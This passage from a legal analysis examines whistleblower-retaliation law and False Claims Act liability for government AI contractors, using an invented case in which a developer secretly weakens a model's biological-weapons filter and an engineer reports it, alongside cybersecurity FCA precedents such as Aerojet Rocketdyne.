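An engineer should also name the rule she thinks the company broke, because she can't know in advance how strict her judge will be. A federal court in Virginia dismissed a case partly because the employee had never identified one despite several chances, according to PubKGroup, a procurement news service. For defense contractors, the DFARS's *Subpart 203.9* requires a reprisal complaint to state the violation that led to the disclosure. Some judges are more lenient. Zuckerman Law's *Protected Whistleblowing Under NDAA Whistleblower Law* endorses Judge Rakoff's view that a whistleblower should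 not have to reach a legal conclusion to be protected.

If the engineer reasonably believes that the company is billing the agency while hiding a breach that matters to payment, she can avoid this question by reporting that as evidence of an FCA violation. The FCA is plainly a law, and false invoices under a contract are plainly related to that contract. It doesn't have to be settled that the invoices are false. But Branch required Fuerst to interpret "gross mismanagement" correctly, and a court might also require someone who relies on the FCA to interpret it correctly.

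### Must the danger involve the contract?

Congress tied most of the categories to a federal contract or grant, and waste to federal funds, but it attached no such condition to "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." The contrast is clearer in *10 USC 4701*, which puts public danger in its own paragraph, after two on Defense Department and NASA contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.903 Policy* also lists public danger without mentioning a contract.

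If courts read those words literally, section 4712 covers far more than breaches of safety terms. It would protect an engineer who reported that an unreleased model gives effective help with biological weapons, even if the government had never bought that model. Her employer would need to hold a federal contract, but the contract could be for an unrelated chatbot and contain no safety term. The promise her employer broke could be a voluntary one.

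A company would have reasonable arguments against this. The statute is about federal contracting, and courts say it aims to protect public money. A complaint goes to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved," which suggests some agency has a stake in the problem. The Small Business Administration seems to assume a connection too, since its *Whistleblower Protection Laws* describes all protected disclosures as being about a federal grant or contract. The court in *Kappouta* also worried about turning a law on contractors into a general employment law.

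The employee has the stronger textual argument. Congress required a link to a contract in the neighboring categories and could easily have repeated that requirement here. Without it, the statute still would not protect every workplace quarrel, because the danger must be substantial, specific and public. But the courts in *Fuerst*, *Kappouta* and *Krzesni* all left the question open, so a careful employee would connect the danger to a contract wherever she truthfully could.

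### Can an AI risk be "specific"?

Courts interpreting section 4712 draw on decisions about the similar law for government employees. In one of those cases, Chambers had told the *Post* that funding for security at national monuments was inadequate. The board that hears federal employees' appeals called this a policy disagreement and ruled that it could be protected only if the policy choice was "not debatable among reasonable people." The Federal Circuit rejected this standard for her safety disclosures in 2008, as it noted in a 2010 decision. An opinion about a policy's consequences can disclose a danger to the public, according to The Employment Law Group's account of the 2008 ruling.

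This distinction is very useful for AI employees because reasonable people disagree about almost every question in AI safety, and a test that excluded debatable judgments would exclude most warnings.

A whistleblower still has to describe the danger with some precision. The factors from *Chambers*, listed in the National Law Review's guide to the contractor law, are the nature of the harm, how likely it is, and when it may occur. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) doubts that many AI risks could meet this standard, because their nature and timing are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree widely about them. She points to a proposal that would protect employees who reasonably believe their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

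The difficulty depends on the warning. Someone who warns that "advanced AI could cause human extinction" names a harm but can't say much about when it might happen or how likely it is. The engineer's warning is much better because she can name the harm and the product, and her tests show how much more often dangerous requests get through. She can't say how likely someone is to use the answers to build a weapon, but few safety engineers in any industry could give that kind of number.

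The weak point in the engineer's claim is that the assistant serves an agency's staff, very few of whom would be planning a biological attack. If the developer made the same change to its public chatbot, the danger would be far greater, but most of it would have nothing to do with the contract. The engineer would then need the court to accept that the danger category doesn't require a connection to the contract. She might also face the objection that defeated Fuerst, that the harm depends on what someone else chooses to do. But Fuerst did not rely on the danger category, and a danger is by definition a harm that may not happen.

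### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

Before going to court under section 4712, an employee must complain to the agency's inspector general within three years of the reprisal. Unless the complaint is frivolous or falls outside the statute, the inspector general has 180 days to investigate and report, and can take up to 180 more if the employee agrees. The agency head then has 30 days to order or deny relief.

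If the agency refuses, or issues no order within 210 days of her complaint, she then has two years to sue in federal court. The longest extension raises the 210 days to 390. So if the developer fired the engineer at the end of month five and she complained at once, she could usually sue around the end of month twelve, when the contract was over, or about month eighteen with the extension.

The burden of proof in court favors the employee. She has to show only that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the reprisal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure.

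The disclosure must come before the employer decides to let the employee go. Krzesni spoke to a federal official about the Hawaii money on May 8, 2023, but the school district had begun discussing his nonrenewal with its lawyer on May 2. Even if the call was a protected disclosure, it could not have caused an earlier decision. An employee can lose her case by reporting before anyone has broken a rule or after her employer has decided to let her go.

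An agency can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay her legal costs and compensatory damages, including back pay. If the company disobeys, the agency must ask a court to enforce the order, and the court can add exemplary damages. The company has 60 days to appeal, but an appeal does not automatically suspend the order. At AI companies, an employee's largest loss may be shares she has not yet received. The statute doesn't mention shares, so she would have to claim them as damages or as part of her terms of employment.

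An employee can lose even with an inspector general's support. The Defense Department's inspector general found Kappouta's complaint valid and recommended that she get her job back, but she still had to sue, and the courts dismissed her case without a trial.

The success rate of complaints is hard to establish because they go to separate inspectors general across the government and many disputes end in private settlements. The appellate record is discouraging. Fuerst, Kappouta and Krzesni all lost. So did a former employee of General Dynamics Information Technology in 2020, according to Venable's *Contractors Performing COVID-19 Relief Work Should Start Preparing for Whistleblower Complaints Now* (2020). But a handful of appeals can't establish the overall success rate, partly because employees with strong cases may settle or win relief from the agency before an appeal.

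### How the other retaliation laws compare

Section 4701 works almost the same way as section 4712. It defines a contract as one "awarded by the head of an agency," so it is less clear whether it covers the "other transactions" the military uses to buy AI. The FCA's own retaliation provision, 31 U.S.C. 3730(h), works quite differently.

| | Section 4712 | Section 4701 | 31 U.S.C. 3730(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
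| Who has protection | Employees of contractors, grantees and those below them | The same, for Defense Department and NASA work | Employees, contractors and agents |
| What they can do | Disclose any of the five kinds of wrongdoing | The same, with public danger in its own paragraph | Take lawful steps toward an FCA suit, or try to stop FCA violations |
| Whom they can tell | Seven kinds of recipient | Essentially the same seven | No list |
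| First step | Complain to the agency's inspector general within three years | Complain to the Defense Department's or NASA's inspector general within three years | Sue in federal court within three years |
| Causation | Contributing factor | Contributing factor | Many courts ask whether the employer would have acted but for the report |
| Pay | Back pay and other damages | Back pay and other damages | Double back pay and other damages |

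The FCA provision offers more money and a faster route to court, and it covers the outside specialist, whom section 4712 may not cover. But it protects only efforts to stop fraud on the government, so a purely technical warning about a filter may not qualify. The Eleventh Circuit requires at least an objectively reasonable belief that the employer is violating the FCA. In an earlier case, the same court found no such belief where the employer had never submitted claims for federal money (Hall Render, *No Claims Means No False Claims and No FCA Whistleblower Protection*, 2021). Anyone working under an unpaid testing agreement could therefore be left unprotected.

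Suppliers' employees may also struggle to win retaliation claims. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled against an engineer whom Honeywell had fired after she raised concerns about avionics software for a Boeing defense contract. Setty (2025) reported in *9th Circ. Backs Honeywell Over Engineer's Retaliation Claims* that the court found any fraud on the government too remote to support her claim. An engineer at a company that supplies an AI model to an integrator is in a similar position.

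An employee doesn't have to prove the fraud to sue for retaliation. In August 2025 the District of Columbia Circuit let a fired employee of Tata Consultancy Services pursue a retaliation claim even though his fraud claim had failed, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Employees can also bring claims under more than one statute. In a case against the defense contractor SAIC, published by Law.co, the court rejected the FCA retaliation claim but sent the claim under the defense contractor law to trial.

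Sections 4712 and 4701 protect people who disclose information but don't mention people who refuse to take part. An engineer fired for refusing to ship the weaker filter would have to show that she had also reported it. A rule for Energy Department contractors also protects some refusals. According to the Department of Energy (2025), employees may refuse work that they believe would violate a federal health or safety law or that makes them reasonably fear serious injury to themselves or others. They must first ask the contractor to fix the problem.

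### Intelligence work and confidentiality agreements

Section 4712 does not apply to the intelligence agencies. It also excludes disclosures by their contractors' employees if the information concerns an intelligence agency's activities or the employee discovered it while providing services to one. Section 4701 has the same exclusion. If a developer sells one model to both a civilian agency and an intelligence agency, an engineer's protection could depend on which project she was working on when she found the weaker filter. Separate laws cover intelligence contracts. Section 4712 does not give anyone a right to disclose classified information.

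No agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive an employee's rights under section 4712. A nondisclosure agreement therefore can't take away her protection for reporting to the inspector general, even if it covers all internal test results. However, the Fifth Circuit held in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) that an employee could still have to take a section 4712 claim to private arbitration, where there is no jury.

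A second rule bars federal funding for contracts that require employees to waive their whistleblower rights, according to a fact sheet from the whistleblower office of the U.S. House of Representatives. The corresponding contract clause, FAR 52.203-19, forbids contractors to require confidentiality agreements that restrict employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to authorized investigators. The clause does not mention safety, so an employee whose warning about a dangerous model did not involve fraud would have to rely on section 4712 instead.

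These rules would not have helped Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI. They protect reports to the authorities, while a nondisparagement agreement like the one he refused to sign mostly restricts what former employees say in public.

### The engineer's choices

The engineer's first email to her manager gives her little protection. She sent it before the seven-day deadline had passed, so the company had not yet broken the notice duty. She also asked whether anyone had told the agency, without alleging that anything was wrong. Her test results make the email stronger than Krzesni's question, and she could argue that they showed a public danger. But her manager may have no responsibility for investigating misconduct, and may be one of the people responsible for not telling the agency. The court in *Fuerst* did not decide whether telling the alleged wrongdoer counts as a protected disclosure.

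She can fix most of this with a second email. After the deadline, she could write to the company's compliance officer, attach the results, cite the notice duty, and say she believes the company has broken it. After the next monthly invoice, she could add that the company is billing the agency while hiding the breach.

The employee would be equally well protected if she sent the same message to the contracting officer, who is without doubt a recipient the law covers. This would also be more useful for safety, because the government can immediately suspend its use of the model. She should keep proof of when she sent the message, since the company might otherwise claim that it decided to fire her before she reported the breach.

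Section 4712 does not protect a contractor employee for giving an interview to a journalist, even if everything she says is true and the danger is serious. The FCA provision does not list who must receive a report, but she would have to show that the interview was a lawful effort to stop fraud. If she tells the contracting officer first and then a journalist, her earlier report remains protected, but the company would say that it fired her for leaking confidential test results, and it might well be able to prove it.

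## When a broken safety term makes an invoice false

The developer in the invented case broke its contract by failing to give notice of the weaker filter within the first seven days of month four. A customer can usually claim compensation for losses caused by a supplier's breach. The FCA is much harsher, but it applies to fraud rather than breach of contract.

The leading decision on when a broken contract term makes an invoice false is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). The government argued that a company commits fraud whenever it knowingly bills while hiding a breach that would entitle the government to refuse payment. Its lawyers accepted that, under this rule, a health clinic whose contract requires American-made staplers would violate the FCA if it used foreign staplers and billed without saying so. The court rejected the argument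 and wrote that the act is not for punishing "garden-variety breaches of contract."

A relator must prove that an invoice was a claim for federal money, that it was false, that the company knew this, and that the falsehood was material. To collect damages as well as penalties, the relator must also show that the government lost money because of the violation.

### What counts as a claim

The FCA's liability section, *False claims* in the U.S. Code, defines a claim as a request for money or property presented to a federal officer, employee or agent. A request to a contractor, grantee or other recipient also counts if the money will serve a government program and the government provides or reimburses any part of it. A developer's invoice to a reseller can therefore be a claim even if no official sees it.

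The law firm O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) warns that developers who sell to government contractors, and know that government requirements apply to their products, could be liable for causing someone else's false claim. If an integrator bills an agency without knowing that the developer has weakened the model's safeguards, the integrator would not be liable, but the developer still could be.

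In the invented case, the developer sent nine invoices of $1 million each directly to a federal agency after the change, and each invoice is a claim.

### Ways an invoice can be false

The simplest kind of falsehood is an express false certification, in which a company says it has met a requirement when it hasn't. The tense of the statement matters a great deal. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for the City of Detroit, whose reports on transport for disabled passengers used a 40-minute pickup window instead of the required 30. The city had signed a document in which it "agrees to comply" with federal requirements. According to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the court held that this was a promise about the future and so couldn't support a fraud claim. Present-tense wording, which would have helped the relators more, entered the city's certifications only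 in 2019, after the conduct at issue.

Most safety terms, including GSA's notice duty, are promises about the future, so the developer does not make a false certification by signing the contract. Its invoices contain no certification.

Under the theory of implied certification, a bill can be false because of what it omits. *Escobar* began with the death of Yarushka Rivera, a teenage patient at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program for poor and disabled people, using codes for services such as individual therapy. The Supreme Court held that these codes were misleading half-truths because anyone reading them would assume the staff had basic qualifications. It compared the clinic to a job applicant who lists his earlier jobs and then his "retirement" but doesn't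 mention that he spent it in prison for bank fraud.

The court approved the theory for cases in which a bill makes specific statements about the goods or services and the company's silence about a material breach makes those statements misleading. It did not decide whether every bill implies that the company is legally entitled to payment.

The engineer's case would depend on whether a court thinks an invoice can be misleading when it lists only the month, the service and the price. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit found similar invoices misleading in a case against Triple Canopy, a security company that billed for guards at an air base in Iraq who could not meet the contract's marksmanship standard. Those invoices listed little more than the number of guards who had worked. By the same reasoning, a bill for an "AI assistant" could be misleading if the safeguards are a core part of what the agency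 ordered. A stricter judge might find the bill true because the agency did receive an assistant that month.

A relator can also argue that the company obtained the contract by fraud. *Escobar* cites a 1943 case in which contractors rigged their bids for federal projects. The government would not have paid them had it known, so their later claims were fraudulent too. An AI developer might run the same risk if its proposal said that it tests whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, when it did no such tests. Because this theory doesn't require a breach of any contract term, it could cover a false description in a voluntary safety framework if the developer used the framework to win the contract. It could also make all twelve invoices false rather than nine.

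But breaking a promise doesn't prove that it was a lie, so the relator would have to show that the developer never intended to send notices when it agreed to. The invented developer changed its filter in response to complaints in month three, which suggests that it wasn't planning to withhold notices when it signed. Some courts may not accept this kind of claim at all. Gibson Dunn notes that the Sixth Circuit has never endorsed the promissory version of the theory in an FCA case.

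The worthless services theory covers work so bad that the government in effect received nothing. In a 2014 nursing home case, the Seventh Circuit held that services are not "worthless" merely because they are "worth less." The theory fails here because the assistant answered the agency's questions as well as before. It might work for a product whose only purpose is safety, such as a monitoring tool that the vendor had switched off.

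Finally, a company violates the act if it knowingly conceals or improperly avoids an obligation to pay the government. Lawyers call this a "reverse" false claim, because the company keeps money instead of requesting it. In March 2026 a South Carolina jury returned a $15 million reverse false claim verdict against a contractor over an obligation to pay for lost government property. The obligation must already exist. According to Gibson Dunn, the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2026 that Tata Consultancy Services had not avoided a debt by obtaining cheaper visas for its workers, because it owed fees only for the visas it had sought.

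This is a problem for safety terms, since GSA's notice duty requires the developer to send information, not money. The U.S. Code counts a retained overpayment as an obligation, so the engineer could argue that the agency overpaid for the weaker assistant and the developer kept the difference. But she would first have to prove the overpayment, which is most of what she would need for an ordinary claim. A reverse claim would fit better if the contract reduced the price for each week a notice was late.

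Implied certification therefore fits the engineer's case best, mainly because it doesn't require the developer to have signed anything false or planned from the start to break the contract. Its main weakness is that the claim then depends heavily on whether the breach was material.

### Whether the agency would have cared

A falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the government's payment decision, or could influence it. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" and told courts to look at how the government actually behaves or would probably behave. A minor breach is not material, and the government's legal right to refuse payment does not by itself make a breach material.

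If the government calls a requirement a condition of payment, that is evidence that the requirement is material, but not proof. A requirement can also be material without that label. The court gave the example of an order for guns that doesn't say the guns must shoot, since any supplier would know that the buyer cares about this.

This limits the value of a White House budget office statement that safety lawyers might otherwise rely on. The office had declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment," as Baker Botts pointed out in *GSA’s New AI Clause*, its analysis of the March draft. Even if the declaration also covers the final clause, a court would treat it as one piece of evidence. It would be much less persuasive if agencies had kept paying vendors they knew were in breach.

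How an agency reacts to breaches usually matters more than what its documents say. The Supreme Court described three situations:

| What the government did | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It consistently refuses to pay when a company breaks this requirement, and the company knows it | The requirement is material |
| It regularly pays this type of claim in full although it knows of such breaches, and has signaled no change | Strong evidence that the requirement is not material |
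| It paid this particular claim in full although it knew of the breach | Very strong evidence that the requirement is not material |

GSA's clause is so new that agencies have had almost no time to establish a pattern of responses, so the first few that learn of a weakened safeguard could influence many later cases. If they withhold payment or suspend the model, the notice duty will be easier to enforce against other developers, but if they do nothing, they will help those developers argue that nobody cares about the duty.

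Under the same rule, the engineer could weaken a False Claims Act case by telling the contracting officer about the breach, which is her safest way to report it. If the officer reads her test results in month six and the agency still pays the remaining invoices in full, the developer will cite those payments as very strong evidence that the breach was immaterial. It will also argue that the agency would have paid the earlier invoices if it had known about the breach.

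The engineer's lawyers could cite the First Circuit's decision when *Escobar* returned there later in 2016. The court allowed the suit to continue and distinguished knowing about an allegation from knowing that a company has broken a rule. An agency might therefore keep paying while it investigates without harming the case much. The distinction would be less useful here because the engineer's evidence includes the developer's own test results, which give the agency more than an allegation.

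The agency might also keep paying because its staff depend on the assistant. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, Jessica Tillipman warned of the disruption when an agency has to stop using an AI tool it has depended on for months. A relator could cite this dependence to explain why an agency tolerated a breach it considered serious. A judge might be unsympathetic, because the agency still chose to pay rather than lose the product.

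AI contractors have another defense. Fina and Suzor point out that agencies accept some uncertainty when they buy a new technology, so a court may conclude that the government knowingly took the risk of a flawed model. This defense is reasonable for wrong answers, which every buyer of a language model should expect. It is weaker when the developer has hidden a deliberate change, because an agency that accepts imperfect filters hasn't agreed to let the developer conceal that one has become worse.

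### What the company knew

A company violates the FCA only if it knew that its claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the risk, so an honest mistake is not a violation. The company need not have intended to defraud the government. Under *Escobar*, the company must also have known that the requirement was material, although recklessness is enough here too.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that knowledge depends on what a company actually believed when it submitted the claim, not on what someone else could reasonably have believed. This ended a defense that companies had used for years when a requirement was ambiguous, in which their lawyers proposed a reasonable interpretation that made the claim true, even if nobody at the company had believed it at the time. SuperValu and Safeway had to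 report their "usual and customary" drug prices to public health programs. They reported their full retail prices, although they offered many customers discounts. The relators had evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were the correct ones and tried to hide them from regulators.

The invented developer's lawyers could argue that "material change" covers only large reductions in guardrails. Since *SuperValu*, that argument can rebut the claim that the developer acted knowingly only if the people responsible believed it when they sent the invoices. The manager's reply that the change was "routine" is some evidence that they believed it, but an internal message saying that the agency would probably suspend the assistant if it found out would be strong evidence against that.

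A company's attempts to change a rule can also show how it understood the rule. In 2026 the Fourth Circuit revived a suit against Forest Laboratories, a drug company that had not added its discounts together when it reported its lowest prices. Forest had written to the Medicare and Medicaid agency asking for wording that would not require this, and the agency refused. Gibson Dunn reports that the court relied on the letter, and on the agency's later guidance, to infer that Forest knew of the risk. Similarly, an AI developer that asked GSA to narrow the notice duty and failed could struggle to argue later that it had always thought the duty was narrow. Comments from a trade group such as BSA would be less damaging, because they don't show what a particular member believed.

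In a large company, the knowledge needed to prove fraud may be split among employees. The engineer knows about the filter, a contracts lawyer knows about the notice duty, and a clerk sends the invoices. In a 2010 case against the contractor SAIC, the D.C. Circuit held that a relator can't prove knowledge by adding together what several innocent employees knew. The engineer's email to the compliance officer would therefore help the fraud case as well as protect her job, because it would tell one responsible person about the test results, the missed deadline and the billing.

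AI will make knowledge harder to prove in some cases. Fina and Suzor expect contractors to argue that a model's faults emerged on their own and that nobody at the company understood them. That argument would be plausible if a filter had become less reliable after an unrelated update, but it wouldn't help a developer that changed the threshold on purpose and had an engineer measure the result. The engineer's records would be especially important because, as Fina and Suzor also note, the earlier version of the model may no longer exist when a lawsuit begins.

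### Promises of reasonable efforts

Many of GSA's terms require only "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts," which makes falsity harder to prove because the developer promises to try rather than to succeed. The relator has to show that the developer's efforts were unreasonable, and experts may disagree about how much testing is enough. Courts are divided on whether disagreement between experts can establish falsity. In 2019 the Eleventh Circuit held that a hospice doctor's judgment about a patient is not false merely because another doctor reasonably disagrees, but in 2020 the Third Circuit held that a jury could find such a judgment false.

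The wording also affects whether a developer acted knowingly, though less than it did before *SuperValu*. A developer can't escape liability just because "reasonable efforts" is vague. If its managers believed they were doing too little and billed anyway, it acted knowingly. But few managers write such beliefs down, and a company that honestly thinks its efforts were reasonable is not committing fraud, even if it is wrong. The pharmacies in *SuperValu* could have learned what "usual and customary" meant by asking, but nobody can tell a developer exactly how many accuracy tests are reasonable.

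An "efforts" term therefore helps a relator mainly in extreme cases. If a developer canceled all its accuracy tests and told the agency that they were continuing, the relator could point to a false statement and wouldn't need to argue about what is reasonable.

### The arguments in the engineer's case

The engineer's lawyers would say that the notice duty exists so that the agency, rather than the developer, can decide whether a weaker model is still acceptable. The agency has the right to suspend the assistant at any time, but it can't use that right sensibly if the developer hides changes. The hidden change concerned biological weapons, and the developer had measured its effect. Like the supplier of guns that don't shoot, the developer knew without being told that the customer would care. Each invoice then requested the full price without mentioning the change.

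The developer would reply that the contract allowed it to weaken the filter without permission. Its only breach was failing to send a short email notifying the agency, which would have received the same product either way. The clause gives the agency remedies for missing notice, including suspension and termination, and does not make payment depend on the notice. The agency never used its right to test the filter, and very few of its staff would ever ask about biological weapons. The developer would also argue that if this is fraud, so is nearly every late report under a federal contract.

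The developer is correct that the agency had no right to the old filter. But if officials had learned from the email that their assistant had become more willing to help with biological weapons, they might well have suspended it that afternoon and stopped paying for it. A judge who took the engineer's allegations as true could therefore reasonably let her case proceed. At trial, much would depend on what officials said they would have done and on what they did when they found out.

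### What nine false invoices would cost

The penalty for each false claim is between $14,308 and $28,619, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). These amounts normally rise with inflation every year, but they did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data, according to White House budget director Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026). For nine false invoices, the penalties total between $128,772 and $257,571.

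The government can collect penalties even if it lost nothing, but the penalties alone wouldn't worry a large developer. They amount to less than 3 percent of the $9 million the agency paid on those invoices.

Damages can be much larger. The Supreme Court's usual measure, from *United States v. Bornstein* (1976), is the difference between what the product would have been worth if it had met the contract and what it was actually worth. If the assistant was worth 10 percent less after the change, the agency lost $900,000, which comes to $2.7 million when tripled. With the penalties, the developer would owe between $2,828,772 and $2,957,571, plus the costs of the lawsuit.

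The 10 percent is an assumption that the parties would dispute, because no market sets a separate price for a filter against biological weapons. The developer could argue that the assistant had become more valuable because it refused fewer innocent questions. It would also argue again that the contract allowed the change, and that the missing notice therefore cost the agency nothing. The engineer's lawyers would need evidence that the agency would have stopped using the assistant or demanded a discount.

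They might instead claim the whole $9 million ($27 million when tripled), arguing that the agency would have bought nothing if it had known. This is ambitious, because in the SAIC case the D.C. Circuit threw out an award based on the full payments after the jury had not been allowed to consider the value of the work SAIC had done. Here, the agency used the assistant every day, so a jury would probably find that it was worth something.

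A developer that discovers the problem early can reduce the damages it owes by reporting it. The court may double the damages instead of tripling them if the developer tells federal investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning about the violation, cooperates fully, and comes forward before any case has begun and before it knows of an investigation. In the invented case, this would save $900,000 if the developer had already sent all nine invoices. Reporting the problem in month five would save more, because the developer would presumably stop sending false invoices.

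The number of penalties may change if the developer sells through another company. In *Bornstein*, a subcontractor sent three shipments of falsely labeled electron tubes to a prime contractor, which then sent the government 35 invoices. The court allowed three penalties against the subcontractor, one for each shipment. A developer that supplies a reseller could similarly argue that the court should count the developer's acts rather than the reseller's invoices.

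### Licenses for less than a dollar

These calculations assume that the agency pays a normal price, but many agencies haven't. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that it would offer ChatGPT for $1 per agency through OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates deals for the whole government. Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. FedScoop reported that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI under the program, which gave about 3.4 million people access to the tools.

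Suppose an agency pays 47 cents for a year's license, and the developer secretly weakens the filter before sending its only invoice. The table compares this with the $12 million order, again assuming the product was worth 10 percent less.

| | $12 million order | 47-cent license |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices after the change | 9 | 1 |
| Amount paid on them | $9,000,000 | $0.47 |
| Government's loss | $900,000 | About 5 cents |
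| Triple damages | $2,700,000 | About 14 cents |
| Penalties | $128,772 to $257,571 | $14,308 to $28,619 |
| Total | $2,828,772 to $2,957,571 | $14,308 to $28,619 |

An agency that buys a license for 47 cents probably receives only one invoice, at the start. If the developer weakens the filter three months later, that invoice was still true when the developer sent it, so there may be no false claim. The developer could also argue that no official seriously deliberates over paying 47 cents, so nothing it hid could have influenced the decision to pay.

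A relator would have almost no incentive to sue, because a share of a $14,308 penalty is a poor reward for risking a career. Combining many agencies' orders in one suit wouldn't change this much. If one developer held 120 orders and sent one false invoice for each, its penalties would total between about $1.7 million and $3.4 million. No developer is likely to have had that many, because the 120 or so orders were for several companies' products.

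A developer could also challenge the penalties as unconstitutionally excessive, since the minimum penalty is about 100,000 times the triple damages. Courts are already considering less extreme cases. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) describes two healthcare verdicts whose penalties were disproportionately high compared with the triple damages, and the defendants have appealed.

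The relator's best response is to measure the loss by what the license was worth rather than what it cost. *Bornstein* compares market values, and someone who buys a valuable painting for a dollar still loses a lot if the seller damages it before delivery. If an agency's license would normally cost $12 million, a 10 percent reduction in its value is $1.2 million, or $3.6 million when tripled. GSA supplied some evidence of what these licenses are worth when it announced a new agreement with OpenAI in 2026 and credited its AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings. The developer would answer that the government can't lose money it never spent. The relator's argument seems respectable, but a lawyer would be taking a large risk by spending years on a case that depended on it.

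Nominal prices are becoming less common. On November 25, 2026, *Buy SI*, GSA's price list for AI tools, offered Google's models for 47 cents, xAI's for 42 cents and Perplexity's for 25 cents per agency, but these offers end in February or March 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies by usage, at discounts of 50 and 40 percent. OpenAI's agreement includes GSA's AI terms and has no minimum order. A developer that charges by usage sends regular invoices for more than nominal amounts, so a hidden breach could again become expensive.

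If a developer hides a weakened filter during a 47-cent trial and the agency then signs a paid contract because it trusts the product, a relator could argue that the developer obtained the paid contract by fraud. Damages would then depend on the price of that contract, even though the breach happened during the trial.

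## What cases over cybersecurity and other non-price promises show

No court has decided a case like the engineer's, so the best evidence of how one might go comes from cybersecurity. A contractor's promise to protect government data is a lot like a promise to maintain a model's safeguards. Both are technical, the agency can't easily check either, and a company can break either for years without anyone noticing any harm. Whistleblowers have sued over cybersecurity promises since at least 2015, and the Justice Department has made these cases a priority since 2021.

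### How security standards entered defense contracts

In November 2013 the Defense Department added a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, to its supplement to the FAR. The clause required contractors holding sensitive technical information to implement a list of specific security controls. A contractor could use a different method if it explained why that was good enough. In August 2015 the department added more controls and began requiring written approval for any alternative before awarding a contract, though it later gave companies until the end of 2017 to comply. NASA's clause allowed no alternatives. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum and Order Re* (2022) recounts this history.

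Since 2017 the controls have come from Special Publication 800-171 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses CAISI. A defense contractor scores itself against them on a scale from -203 to 110. The score makes enforcement much easier because a company that reports 110 without having the controls has told its customer something false, while people can argue for years about whether a company's security is "adequate".

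Companies grade their own cybersecurity, which is an obvious weakness. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors gave it -170. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* credits those assessors with finding the problem and mentions no whistleblower. An agency's own tests of an AI model could also reveal inaccurate self-assessments.

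Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, the Pentagon had planned to make many contractors hire outside assessors from November 10, 2026. In July it suspended that requirement but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). Officials feared that the program would drive companies out of defense work, and SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that it would cost small businesses over $7 billion. The underlying security duties still apply. For now, the Pentagon mostly trusts contractors' own scores and relies on audits and the FCA to punish false ones.

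### The Justice Department's 2021 initiative

On October 6, 2021, the Justice Department announced a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to use the FCA against companies that knowingly sold deficient security products, misrepresented their security practices, or violated duties to monitor and report security incidents. The last category is closest to GSA's notice duty, because in both cases the violation is a failure to report.

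The department reached nine cybersecurity settlements worth a total of $52 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report. They averaged just under $6 million and made up less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion the government recovered under the FCA that year. But the department says such resolutions more than tripled in each of the past two years. Brenna Jenny, a department official, has said the aim is to punish companies for misrepresenting their compliance, not for being the victims of a data breach. If the department took the same approach to AI, a developer would face little risk if a clever new attack got past its filter, but more if it had hidden its own decision to weaken the filter.

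### Aerojet Rocketdyne and the question of materiality

Aerojet Rocketdyne makes propulsion systems for missiles and space vehicles. Brian Markus, its senior director for cybersecurity until September 2015, filed a qui tam suit the following month. He claimed that Aerojet had fraudulently obtained contracts by hiding how far it fell short of the Defense Department's and NASA's security clauses.

An outside audit in 2014 found that Aerojet met 5 of the 59 controls the defense clause required. That September, Aerojet claimed to meet 10 in a table it sent to the Army, and it sent the same table to other agencies. Aerojet never explained the difference in court. Another firm that tested the company's network broke in within four hours.

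Aerojet had a good defense on materiality. It had told agencies several times that it did not comply, and they kept giving it contracts. They also gave contracts to other companies they knew did not comply. Under *Escobar*, that counts strongly against materiality.

In February 2022, the court nevertheless let the fraud claim go to trial. It held that Aerojet's disclosures might have been too incomplete to give the agencies actual knowledge of the violations. Telling an official that a contractor is not fully compliant doesn't tell them that it meets only 5 of 59 controls. The court also refused to draw conclusions from contracts with other companies without evidence of how badly those companies had fallen short. In an earlier ruling, described on JD Supra, it had found that the degree of compliance could matter to the government even if the government never expected full compliance.

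AI developers will probably argue that every agency buys models knowing that their filters are imperfect. Under the reasoning in *Aerojet*, this general knowledge would not show that an agency knew about and accepted a particular change.

But the court held only that a reasonable jury could find the security clauses material, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Markus also lost much of his case before trial. Of the 18 contracts he listed, the court dropped six because agencies awarded them after he sued, and five because he had no evidence that they contained or incorporated the security clauses. He argued that other contract documents contained some of the missing clauses, but he didn't produce those documents, and the court did not read the clauses into the contracts. A relator suing over GSA's AI clause could have the same problem, since many older contracts lack the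 clause and an engineer rarely sees the full contract.

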